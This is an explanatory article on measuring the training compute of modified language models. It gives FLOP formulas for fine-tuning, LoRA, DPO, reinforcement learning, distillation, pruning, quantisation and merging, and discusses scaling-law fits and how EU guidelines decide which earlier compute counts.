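# Measuring the effective training compute of fine-tuned, distilled, pruned and quantised models

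## What is training compute, and why does modifying a model make it hard to state?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Chip makers quote a similar-looking unit, FLOP per second, which measures speed. For example, Nvidia's A100, a chip built for AI work, can perform 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9e20 FLOP (shorthand for 1.9 × 10^20).

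People count these operations because the total gives a rough idea of what a model can do before anyone has tested it. Models trained with more compute have generally predicted text better, and models that predict text better have tended to do better on practical tasks. Regulators use the total as a first filter for models that may need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Developers need the total to budget their training runs and to know in advance whether such rules will apply. Researchers who compare models use it to separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

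A single number works well enough for all of them if one developer trains a model once, from random starting values, and nobody modifies it afterwards. If someone then trains the model further, removes parts of it or uses it to train another model, several different numbers could reasonably be called the resulting model's training compute.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, usually billions of them, arranged in successive layers. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training alternates between a forward pass, which runs text through the layers to get these probabilities, and a backward pass, which works back from the errors to find how each parameter should change. The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token,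 so lower is better. It is calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

The cost of both passes follows from what a parameter does. In the forward pass the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter and token. The backward pass does this kind of work twice: once to find how the loss depends on a layer's parameters, and once to find how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the error signal can travel on to the layer before. That adds four operations. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total C is therefore

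C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule leaves out some operations, mainly in attention, the part of the network that relates the tokens of a passage to one another and needs more computation per token as the passage gets longer. The omission is usually small. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counts the operations component by component for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and gets totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. For Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares a simple estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06e25 FLOP. For models that activate only part of their network for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

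A hypothetical base model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has a training compute of 6 × 8e9 × 1.5e13 = 7.2e23 FLOP.

The other way to reach a total starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically 20% to 60% in language-model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% utilisation, a thousand chips, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision), would perform the base model's 7.2e23 FLOP in 500 hours, or about three weeks.

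Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when the thresholds of interest lie a factor of ten apart. The choice of method still matters for modified models, because the hardware formula covers everything the chips did but cannot separate two jobs that share a chip or account for work done on someone else's machines. The 6ND rule lets a developer assign operations to each stage of training if the parameter and token counts for that stage are known.

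### From operations to loss

Neither formula says how good the resulting model is. For that, researchers use scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from model size and amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models and adjusted five constants until the formula matched the final losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

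L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training. The exponents set how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. Doubling N cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling D cuts the third by about 18%.

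This is a historical fit, and its constants have not held up. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the same formula again. They got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Two mistakes explain most of the difference. The original paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting software also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them; the original team has confirmed this. The published constants imply that the best use of a compute budget is to train on around 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with the original team's two other methods and with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they trained on 1.4 trillion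 tokens to test their conclusions.

For the base model the two versions give these values:

| Constants | Irreducible loss | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 1.82 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

The totals look close, but the data terms differ, which matters when converting a difference in loss into an equivalent amount of training. If a change lowers the base model's loss by 0.007, it is equivalent to doubling the training data under the refit, but to only about 37% more data under the published constants.

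The law also shows that even unmodified models trained with equal compute can have different losses. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla took about 5.9e23 FLOP, less than the base model's 7.2e23. Yet both versions of the law predict a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.94 and 1.97), because the base model had an unusually long training run for its size. Developers may accept the higher loss because a smaller model is cheaper to use.

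The numbers for the base model are more illustrations than forecasts, because its 1,875 training tokens per parameter is well outside the range of the data used to fit the law. The runs of Hoffmann and colleagues covered ratios from about 0.04 to 341, according to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026), which also shows that fits to a narrow range of ratios predict badly outside it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) tested the formula on extremely long runs and found it too inflexible to fit smaller and larger models at once.

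The formula itself causes some of the trouble. It doesn't distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones, and it cannot represent overfitting, where a model that is large for its data gets worse on new text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose an extended formula that corrects both faults. It predicted held-out runs better than the original on all five published language-model datasets they tried. They also say that a fit of either formula holds only for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe.

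Compute estimates read off a loss curve can vary widely when the curve is extrapolated far beyond the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of scaling data and searched for alternative constants that matched the observations at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same target loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, but in a synthetic example two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed about 75-fold. Extrapolation over such distances can arise in practice. The base model's total compute is 240 times the largest fixed budget (3e21 FLOP) in the isoFLOP experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, which compare models of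 different sizes at equal compute.

The advice on how to divide a compute budget seems more robust. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes in the original paper can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%. All three give about 20 tokens per parameter.

### Ways of modifying a model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, either on additional data or by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The forward and backward passes work as they did in the original training, but the run is normally much shorter.

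Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, or it may train on text the teacher has written. In the second case, there is no clear line between distillation and the use of synthetic data, which is any training data written by a model.

Pruning removes parts of a trained model, such as individual parameters (weights) or whole layers. The developer usually retrains what is left to recover some of the lost performance.

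Quantisation stores or runs a model's numbers with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The model keeps all its parameters and takes up less memory, but rounding introduces errors. The simplest form of quantisation needs no further training.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one model, for instance by averaging them. The original models may be snapshots from a single training run or models that different teams have fine-tuned on different data.

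### Three quantities under one name

The term "a modified model's compute" may refer to direct compute, the operations used for the modification itself. It may also cover inherited compute, which went into the models that this one was built from or taught by. For a fine-tuned version of the base model, the inherited compute is 7.2e23 FLOP. For a distilled student, it could include the training of a much larger teacher. People disagree about how much of this history to count in a total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large run, whereas Erben and colleagues start from everything that directly updates the final model's parameters.

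Effective compute is the training compute that a stated reference recipe (a fixed architecture, dataset and training method) would need, from scratch, to match the modified model's measured performance. Unlike direct and inherited compute, which record operations already performed, it describes a hypothetical training run, so its value depends on the chosen recipe and on the scaling law used to extrapolate it. Heim and Koessler stress that it is also relative to a particular measure of performance, which may be loss or a benchmark score.

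The recorded count and the effective compute can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer prunes the base model from 8 billion to 4 billion parameters and retrains it on 100 billion tokens. The retraining takes 6 × 4e9 × 1e11 = 2.4e21 FLOP, which raises the recorded total by 0.3%, from 7.2e23 to 7.224e23. The smaller model will probably predict text less well than the base model. Under the refitted law, a model with 4 billion parameters cannot get below a loss of about 2.04 with any amount of data, and the base model's loss is 2.02. Under the published constants, the smaller model could match the base model's loss, but only after some 265 trillion tokens. Both versions of the law describe models trained from scratch, so they are only a guide to what a pruned model can do. If they hold for this one, its effective compute has dropped below 7.2e23 FLOP while its recorded count has gone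 up.

Fine-tuning usually adds little to a model's training compute. Training the base model on another billion tokens takes 4.8e19 FLOP, less than 0.01 per cent of the original total. But Erben and colleagues note that modest amounts of compute at this stage can substantially improve specific abilities. Researchers express such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. A model fine-tuned on mathematics may show a large gain on a mathematics test and none in predicting ordinary text.

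## How many operations does each kind of modification use?

A modification's direct compute is the sum of its forward passes (2ND operations) and backward passes (4ND), so most techniques use a multiple of ND operations. The multiple depends on which models have to run, how many times they process each token, and how much of the backward pass the developer can skip.

### Supervised and preference tuning

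Full fine-tuning updates every parameter and uses 6ND FLOP, like the original training. For the base model, that is 4.8e19 FLOP for a billion tokens. D counts tokens processed, so three passes over the same billion tokens use three times as many FLOP.

Large developers fine-tune on far more data. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised tuning of Llama 3 405B took 3.5e23 FLOP, about 1% of its pre-training. They knew the number of training steps (about 9,000) but not the batch size, so they assumed the 16 million tokens per step used in pre-training, which gives about 144 billion tokens. If Meta used smaller batches, the true FLOP count is proportionally lower.

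Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices, called adapters, alongside them. The forward pass still runs through the frozen weights, at two operations each. The error signal also has to travel back through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers, which takes another two. The computer skips only the last two operations, those that work out how each frozen weight should change. The cost is therefore

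C ≈ 4 × N × D + 6 × A × D

where A is the number of adapter parameters. For the base model with 80 million adapter parameters and a billion tokens, this gives about 3.2e19 FLOP. LoRA saves a third of the operations, which is less than people might expect from a method that trains 1% as many parameters. (Its bigger saving is in memory.) If a developer trains only the last few layers, the backward pass can stop there, and the frozen layers before them cost just 2 operations per parameter and token.

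*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) counts a LoRA update as at least 85% of the compute of a full update, to allow for operations that the frozen weights still require. The 4ND rule gives 67%, so two teams could report update compute about 1.3 times apart for the same run.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, which processes the same tokens once. This extra forward pass brings the total to 8ND operations. For Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, Erben and colleagues calculate 8 × 405e9 × 150e6 ≈ 5e20 FLOP. The original training took about 4e25 FLOP, so preference tuning added roughly 0.001%. This estimate excludes the compute used to produce the pairs,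 in which a pool of models wrote responses and another model graded them.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training data, so a count of the updates alone misses much of the work. For a run with T generated tokens, the parts are:

- Generation: the model writes answers, at 2N operations per token.
- Scoring: a reward model with R parameters reads them, at 2R per token. A simple rule that compares the final answer with a key costs almost nothing.
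- Reference passes: in many methods, a frozen copy of the starting model processes the same text so that the trained model does not drift too far from it. This takes 2N per token.
- Updates: the forward and backward passes take 6N per token, multiplied by E if the developer uses each batch E times.

Together they give

C ≈ (2N + 2R + 2N + 6EN) × T

With a reward model as large as the trained model and one update per batch, the total is 12NT operations, excluding prompts. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) includes prompts by giving the number of update operations per batch as E × 6NB(Lp + Lr), for B examples with prompts of length Lp and responses of length Lr. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that uses more operations, also trains a value model to predict the reward. If that model is as large as the others, it adds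 8NT operations, with 2NT for making the predictions and 6NT for learning from them.

Suppose a developer gives the base model 100,000 problems and has it write 16 answers to each. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the model generates 3.2 billion tokens. Generation, scoring and reference passes take 5.1e19 FLOP each, and the updates take 1.5e20. The total is 3.1e20 FLOP, about 0.04% of the original training compute.

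The share of operations used for updates depends on how the reward is computed. Wilhelm and Kao trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the best runs used about 72% of the operations for updates when the rewards were rule-based, and about 44% when they came from a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. These percentages are weak evidence about how to train well, because they follow almost entirely from how the operations are counted. If updates use 6 × 0.85 operations per parameter and generation uses 2, updates take 72% of the total whatever the developer does. Adding 7 billion parameters to the forward passes lowers that to 43%. A count that leaves out the reward model can therefore miss a large share of the operations.

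Generation can also use far more operations than everything else. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, searched through possible continuations before each move of its practice games. According to Erben and colleagues, this search took about 5.4e13 FLOP per move, some 500 times the 1e11 FLOP used to train on the move. A language-model developer who generates many answers and discards most of them also increases the share of operations that goes to generation.

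### Why chip time misleads for reinforcement learning

In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so it can use each weight many times after fetching it from memory. When a model generates text, it produces each answer one token at a time, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every step and spends much of its time waiting. Generating many answers in parallel helps until the short ones finish, when the chips have to wait for the long ones.

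*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised tuning, and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Its appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning, which shows how uncertain this number is. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) also assumes a lower utilisation for generation than the 40% it uses for ordinary training.

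The hardware formula still works if the developer measures utilisation separately for each stage, but not if someone applies a typical training figure to the whole run. In the example above, suppose the chips have a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second and reach 5% of it during generation and 40% otherwise. Generation then accounts for 17% of the operations but 62% of the chip time. Multiplying the total chip time by 40% of the peak would give 6.7e20 FLOP, more than twice the true figure.

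Real accounts have this problem too. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters published a stage-by-stage count for Thomson-1.0-Large, a modified version of the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion per token. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, used the hardware formula throughout:

| Stage | Assumed utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 85% | 2.5e23 |
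| DPO, two stages | 66% | 5.4e21 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 35% | 3.8e22 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 56% | 1.4e23 |
| Scoring by judge models | 35% and 56% | 2.6e22 |
| Total | | 4.6e23 |

The 85% utilisation figure is suspicious, since language-model training rarely gets above 60%. The continued pre-training covered 200 billion tokens, for which the 6ND rule gives 6 × 17e9 × 2e11 ≈ 2e22 FLOP. That is a twelfth of the figure in the table and implies a true utilisation of about 7%. The 85% is most likely the share of time the chips were busy, which monitoring software commonly reports, whereas the formula needs the share of peak arithmetic they achieved. If so, the other rows are probably too high as well, and the total could be several times too large.

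### The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning

Most developers do not publish how they divide compute between stages, so the evidence is patchy. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate by Ege Erdil that about 20% of its compute went to post-training, the stages after the first large training run. They say they would not have expected such a large share a year earlier.

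A year later, 20% no longer seemed high. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), an announcement from the AI coding tool company Cursor, states that post-training the model used more compute than pre-training its base. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model. For Composer 2.5, which builds on the open model Kimi K2.5, Cursor states that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning combined, so the share for reinforcement learning alone must be lower. In the same proportion, modifying the base model would take about 4.1e24 FLOP, 5.7 times the compute of its original training. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a modification uses little compute compared with training the original model.

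For Thomson-1.0-Large, reinforcement learning, including its scoring, makes up about 44% of the operations that Chen and colleagues counted and about 57% of the chip-hours. Both figures exclude the training of the original Qwen model. Because the two shares differ, it matters whether a published share refers to operations, chip time or money.

These examples come from companies that started with someone else's model and had good reason to concentrate on the later stages. Developers who train from scratch may divide their compute differently. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in 2025, than for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could not easily have used the difference for more post-training because that takes a lot of experimentation and high-quality data, and the company was short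 of time.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses experiments to estimate the best share of each total compute budget for reinforcement learning. It does this by fitting a law that predicts reward from model size, pre-training tokens and reinforcement-learning compute. The best share rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are very small by current standards, so the upward trend is more informative than the percentages.

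### Distillation, pruning, quantisation and merging

Distillation has two costs, the student's training and the teacher's forward passes:

C ≈ 6 × Ns × D + 2 × Nt × D

where Ns and Nt are the parameter counts of student and teacher. If the base model teaches a student with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the student's training takes 2.4e21 FLOP and the teacher's passes take 1.6e21. Once the teacher is more than three times as large as the student, its passes cost more than the student's training. With a 405-billion-parameter teacher they would take 8.1e22 FLOP, about 34 times as much. A developer can save the teacher's outputs and use them again, in which case the second term applies only once. (Whether the teacher's own training belongs in the total is a separate dispute.)

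The same formula applies when the teacher generates the training text, provided that the second term includes the samples the developer discards. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, each token in the final dataset takes 20 operations per teacher parameter to generate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the EU's AI Act, count discarded samples in this way when the data are not public.

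Pruning often starts with calibration, in which the developer runs a little text through the model to see which parts matter least. Running 250,000 tokens through the base model takes 2 × 8e9 × 2.5e5 = 4e15 FLOP. Methods that also need a backward pass use up to three times as many. Almost all of the operations come from retraining, which takes 6ND FLOP, where N is now the pruned model's parameter count.

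Operations are harder to count when pruning sets scattered weights to zero but leaves the layers in place. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero weights. Some Nvidia chips can skip half the weights if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and the hardware formula then needs the peak speed for that mode. But when the zeros are in arbitrary places, ordinary hardware usually multiplies by them anyway, so pruning does not reduce the number of operations performed.

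Quantisation without training rounds each weight, which takes a handful of operations per parameter. Calibration adds a few quadrillion operations, as it does for pruning. Some developers continue to train the model while simulating the rounding, so that it learns to compensate. This is ordinary training and uses about 6ND operations.

Merging uses the fewest operations of any modification. A weighted average of two versions of the base model takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter, or 2.4e10 FLOP, which a modern chip performs in a fraction of a second. Trying out different weightings takes more computation than the merge itself, because the developer has to test each result. Other direct edits to the weights are similar. Before the training described above, Chen and colleagues searched for small changes to the Qwen model's weights that would alter its responses on politically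 contested topics. They estimate that the search took 5.2e19 FLOP and the preference tuning that followed took 4.6e20 FLOP.

### Do low-precision operations count in full?

A chip performs more operations per second, and uses less energy for each, when the numbers have fewer bits. The European Commission still counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule in their measurement guidance, because models trained with the same number of operations in different formats perform almost equally well.

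The hardware formula still depends on precision because it uses the chip's peak speed for the format in use. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu use 9.89e14 FLOP per second at 16 bits and 1.513e15 at 8 bits. Using the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run would overstate the compute by about half. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues suggest using the speed for the smallest format, which tends to give too high a count.

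Elsewhere, though, the same study estimates that the coefficient of ND could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, which stores each weight as a single bit. The estimate is based on published energy figures for a model with 30 billion parameters. The conventional 16-bit version uses 7.66 units of energy for multiplications and additions, 38.3 times as much as BitNet's 0.20. Dividing 6 by 38.3 gives 0.16.

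This calculation undercounts the operations. A one-bit weight can only keep or flip the sign of the incoming number, so no multiplication is needed, but the computer still has to add the result to the running sum. Each weight therefore uses one operation instead of two. Even if this saving applied to every part of training, the coefficient would fall only to 3, which is nearly 19 times the proposed value.

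The energy figures also describe running the model, whereas the coefficient of 6 describes training it. BitNet-style training keeps a higher-precision copy of the weights and computes gradients at higher precision. If only the forward pass used less energy, an energy-based coefficient would be about 4. Energy use also depends on the chip and on the format chosen for comparison. Erben and colleagues quote savings between 8.8-fold and 38.8-fold, and dividing 6 by these gives a coefficient between 0.15 and 0.68.

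The choice affects whether a one-bit version of the base model exceeds 1e23 FLOP, which the European Commission uses as a rough sign of a general-purpose model. The one-bit version would count as 1.9e22 FLOP at 0.16ND and 3.6e23 at 3ND. In the same passage, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations actually performed, which is a better measure of training compute than energy, though energy is a good basis for estimating an electricity bill. A strict reading of "floating-point" could exclude much of a one-bit model's arithmetic, since it can be done with whole numbers, but the Commission's rule of counting all operations equally seems to prevent this.

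### How accurate are the counts?

Erben and colleagues found that the two counting methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the gap was much larger for some models. The European Commission lets developers use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, as long as they document their assumptions. With a 1.4-fold gap, a developer who reports the lower estimate when the higher one is correct is off by 40%, which is over that limit. Reporting the higher estimate when the lower one is correct gives an error of 29%, just within it. Erben and colleagues propose reporting the geometric mean of the two estimates, which in this example would be within 18% of either.

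Chip logs can overstate training compute in predictable ways. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. This recomputation can add 2ND operations, which the Commission's guidelines leave out of the count. The logs may also cover more than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that the rest went to experiments and other work.

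Long texts cause an error in the other direction, because the 6ND rule leaves out attention. Attention increases the number of operations by a fraction of roughly text length / (12 × width), where text length is in tokens and width is the number of values the model carries per token between layers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, which typically has a width of about 4,096, attention adds about 4% on texts of 2,000 tokens and about 65% on texts of 32,000 tokens. This matters for reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning. The Commission's guidelines state the condition for ignoring attention in terms of the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a mistake, since practically every language model would meet that condition.

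For most modifications, the error in the original model's operation count is larger than all the compute the modification adds. A 30% error in the base model's compute would be 2.2e23 FLOP, as much as fine-tuning it on 4.5 trillion tokens would use. The table gives the direct compute of each technique for the base model. N is the number of parameters in the model being trained or run, unless marked otherwise.

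| Modification | Formula | Example | FLOP | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6ND | 1 billion tokens | 4.8e19 | 0.007% |
| LoRA | 4ND + 6AD | 1 billion tokens, 80 million adapter parameters | 3.2e19 | 0.005% |
| DPO | 8ND | 1 billion tokens | 6.4e19 | 0.009% |
| Reinforcement learning | (4N + 2R + 6EN)T | 3.2 billion generated tokens, R = N, E = 1 | 3.1e20 | 0.04% |
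| Distillation | 6NsD + 2NtD | 4-billion-parameter student, 100 billion tokens | 4.0e21 | 0.6% |
| Pruning with retraining | 6ND | cut to 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.4e21 | 0.3% |
| Quantisation with calibration | 2ND | 250,000 tokens | 4e15 | under 0.000001% |
| Quantisation with training | 6ND | 1 billion tokens | 4.8e19 | 0.007% |
| Merging two models | 3N | weighted average | 2.4e10 | practically zero |

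## Which earlier models' compute belongs in the total?

Even when we know how many operations each piece of work took, we still have to decide which pieces belong in a model's total. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 4e11 × 1.5e13 = 3.6e25 FLOP. The teacher then generates one trillion tokens of text, which takes 2 × 4e11 × 1e12 = 8e23 FLOP. The developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student on this text from randomly initialised weights, which takes 6 × 8e9 × 1e12 = 4.8e22 FLOP.

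The student's training compute is 4.8e22 FLOP if only its own training counts, about 8.5e23 if generating the text counts too, and about 3.7e25 if the teacher's training also counts. The highest figure is about 770 times the lowest, and only the highest exceeds the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. A regulator would like the figure to track what the student can do, and developers must be able to calculate it from their own records. These two aims start to conflict once a second model has contributed.

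### How much of the model's own training counts?

Heim and Koessler make the narrowest proposal, which is to count only pre-training compute. Scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so they see no measured relationship that would support a threshold for the sum of all stages. They also considered the later stages too small to matter, since these usually use around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The largest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model called Swift. Finally, many people fine-tune the same model, often without any link to its original developer, and counting later stages would require each of them to measure and report compute again.

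The argument from size is weaker than it was. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but Cursor's figures show that later stages can now take more than pre-training did. Some scaling laws now exist for later stages, though those that include reinforcement learning have been fitted only to small models. Repeated reporting is as much of a burden as before.

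For the student in the example, this rule gives 4.8e22 FLOP, because training on the teacher's text is the student's pre-training. If the developer had started from the 8-billion-parameter base model instead, the same training would count as fine-tuning. The total would then be the base model's 7.2e23 FLOP, excluding the 4.8e22 FLOP used for fine-tuning.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, allows developers to leave out recomputation and discarded branches, and to use approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, developers need to report only the best one in a given period, such as six months.

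The brief does not mention teachers or synthetic data, so a developer who follows it literally would report 4.8e22 FLOP for the student. But its reasoning suggests that the teacher's compute should count too. The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation because it doesn't make the model more capable, and discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. A teacher's text does make the student more capable, and the student's weights do contain information from it.

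### What the teacher supplies

Erben and colleagues propose three rules:

- All computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model counts, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it.
- The regulator uses the geometric mean of the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates.
- Operations that together make up less than 20% of the total need no detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks for it.

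For unclear cases, they count computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. The games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself meet the second condition, because the program's current skill determined which positions it reached, and those positions would be much less useful for training a different program.

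Text generated by a separate teacher model fails both tests. A developer can store it, sell it or train other models on it, so Erben and colleagues treat it like human-written data. They also point out that an auditor would struggle to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it. Under their rules, the student's total is 4.8e22 FLOP.

The answer changes if the teacher supplies probabilities instead of text. Erben and colleagues include this kind of distillation, though for a frozen teacher they count only the forward passes. Suppose the teacher processes a trillion tokens of existing text and outputs its probabilities for each next token. This takes 8e23 FLOP, the same as for writing the text, but these operations now count towards the student's total. The total rises to 8.5e23 FLOP, nearly 18 times what it was when the teacher wrote the text.

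The two test questions don't support this difference. A frozen teacher gives the same probabilities for a fixed text whatever the student's state, and a developer can save them for another student that uses the same tokens. The answer to the second question is clearly yes only when the student generates the text and the teacher scores it. Erben and colleagues have a stronger case in preference tuning, where they count the reference model's passes because its probabilities are of little use outside that training run.

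The European Commission sets a different boundary in the annex to its guidelines of 18 July 2025. Its general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission has less freedom than the academics because a recital of the AI Act names synthetic data generation among the activities that belong in cumulative compute. (The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but that was a Saturday, so the year is probably a slip for 2025.)

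Under the European Commission's rules, developers count the forward passes that produced synthetic data if the data are private, which gives 8.5e23 FLOP for the student. They need not count those passes if the data are publicly accessible, because synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer could therefore cut the student's count to 4.8e22 FLOP by publishing the trillion tokens, without changing the student. The rule for private data applies no matter who ran the teacher, so a company that buys such a dataset needs the seller's records.

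Discarded samples can dominate the count. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, writing the text takes 8e24 FLOP and the student's total under the EU rule is about 8.0e24. That is below the 1e25 threshold, but the Commission allows an error of 30%, and the true figure could be on the other side. At about 12.5 samples for each one kept, the estimate itself exceeds the threshold, without any of the teacher's training in it. In general, the ratio of writing to student training is

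k × Nt / (3 × Ns)

where k is the number of samples generated for each one kept, and Nt and Ns are the parameter counts of teacher and student. The student in the example has a teacher 50 times its size, so even with k = 1 the writing takes almost 17 times as much compute as the training.

Erben and colleagues argue against counting any of the compute used to generate synthetic data, because some samples are discarded. The same dataset could have taken very different amounts of compute to produce, depending on how strict the filter was and how often the teacher model produced usable samples. Their objection is fair, but strict filtering can also produce a better dataset, and counting only the kept samples would miss the compute behind that improvement.

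Such large ratios are probably unusual for whole training runs. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of that model's pre-training compute budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Some of the work is also hard to classify. Kimi K2's developers used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Other developers use models to filter and annotate existing data. Epoch AI leaves all such work out of its public estimates, which count only pre-training and post-training compute.

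### Two EU counts for one student

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. The broader one is cumulative compute, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and it applies when a developer assesses whether a model poses systemic risk. The narrower one includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. It applies to other models, and to checking whether a model exceeds the 1e23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

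On the most natural reading, the student has 4.8e22 FLOP for the general-purpose test and 8.5e23 for the systemic-risk test. It falls below the 1e23 mark even though the writing of its training text took eight times that much compute. The European Commission leaves itself a way out: a model below the mark can still be a general-purpose model if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks competently. If small models trained on the output of large ones become common, such cases may not stay exceptional. (A separate one-third rule, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, decides when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties.)

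### The teacher's own training

The European Commission says developers need not count the compute used to train reward models or the teacher in distillation, even if the teacher and the student are the same model. Taken literally, this would let a developer who distilled a model from itself leave out the model's original training. But the Commission also says the total should include all compute that directly updated the model's parameters, and this presumably takes priority.

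Not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets them to mean that a distilled or quantised version carries the original model's compute. This makes sense for a quantised version, which contains the original's weights, rounded. It is hard to reconcile with the annex for a distilled student, because the teacher's training updated the teacher's parameters and not the student's. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

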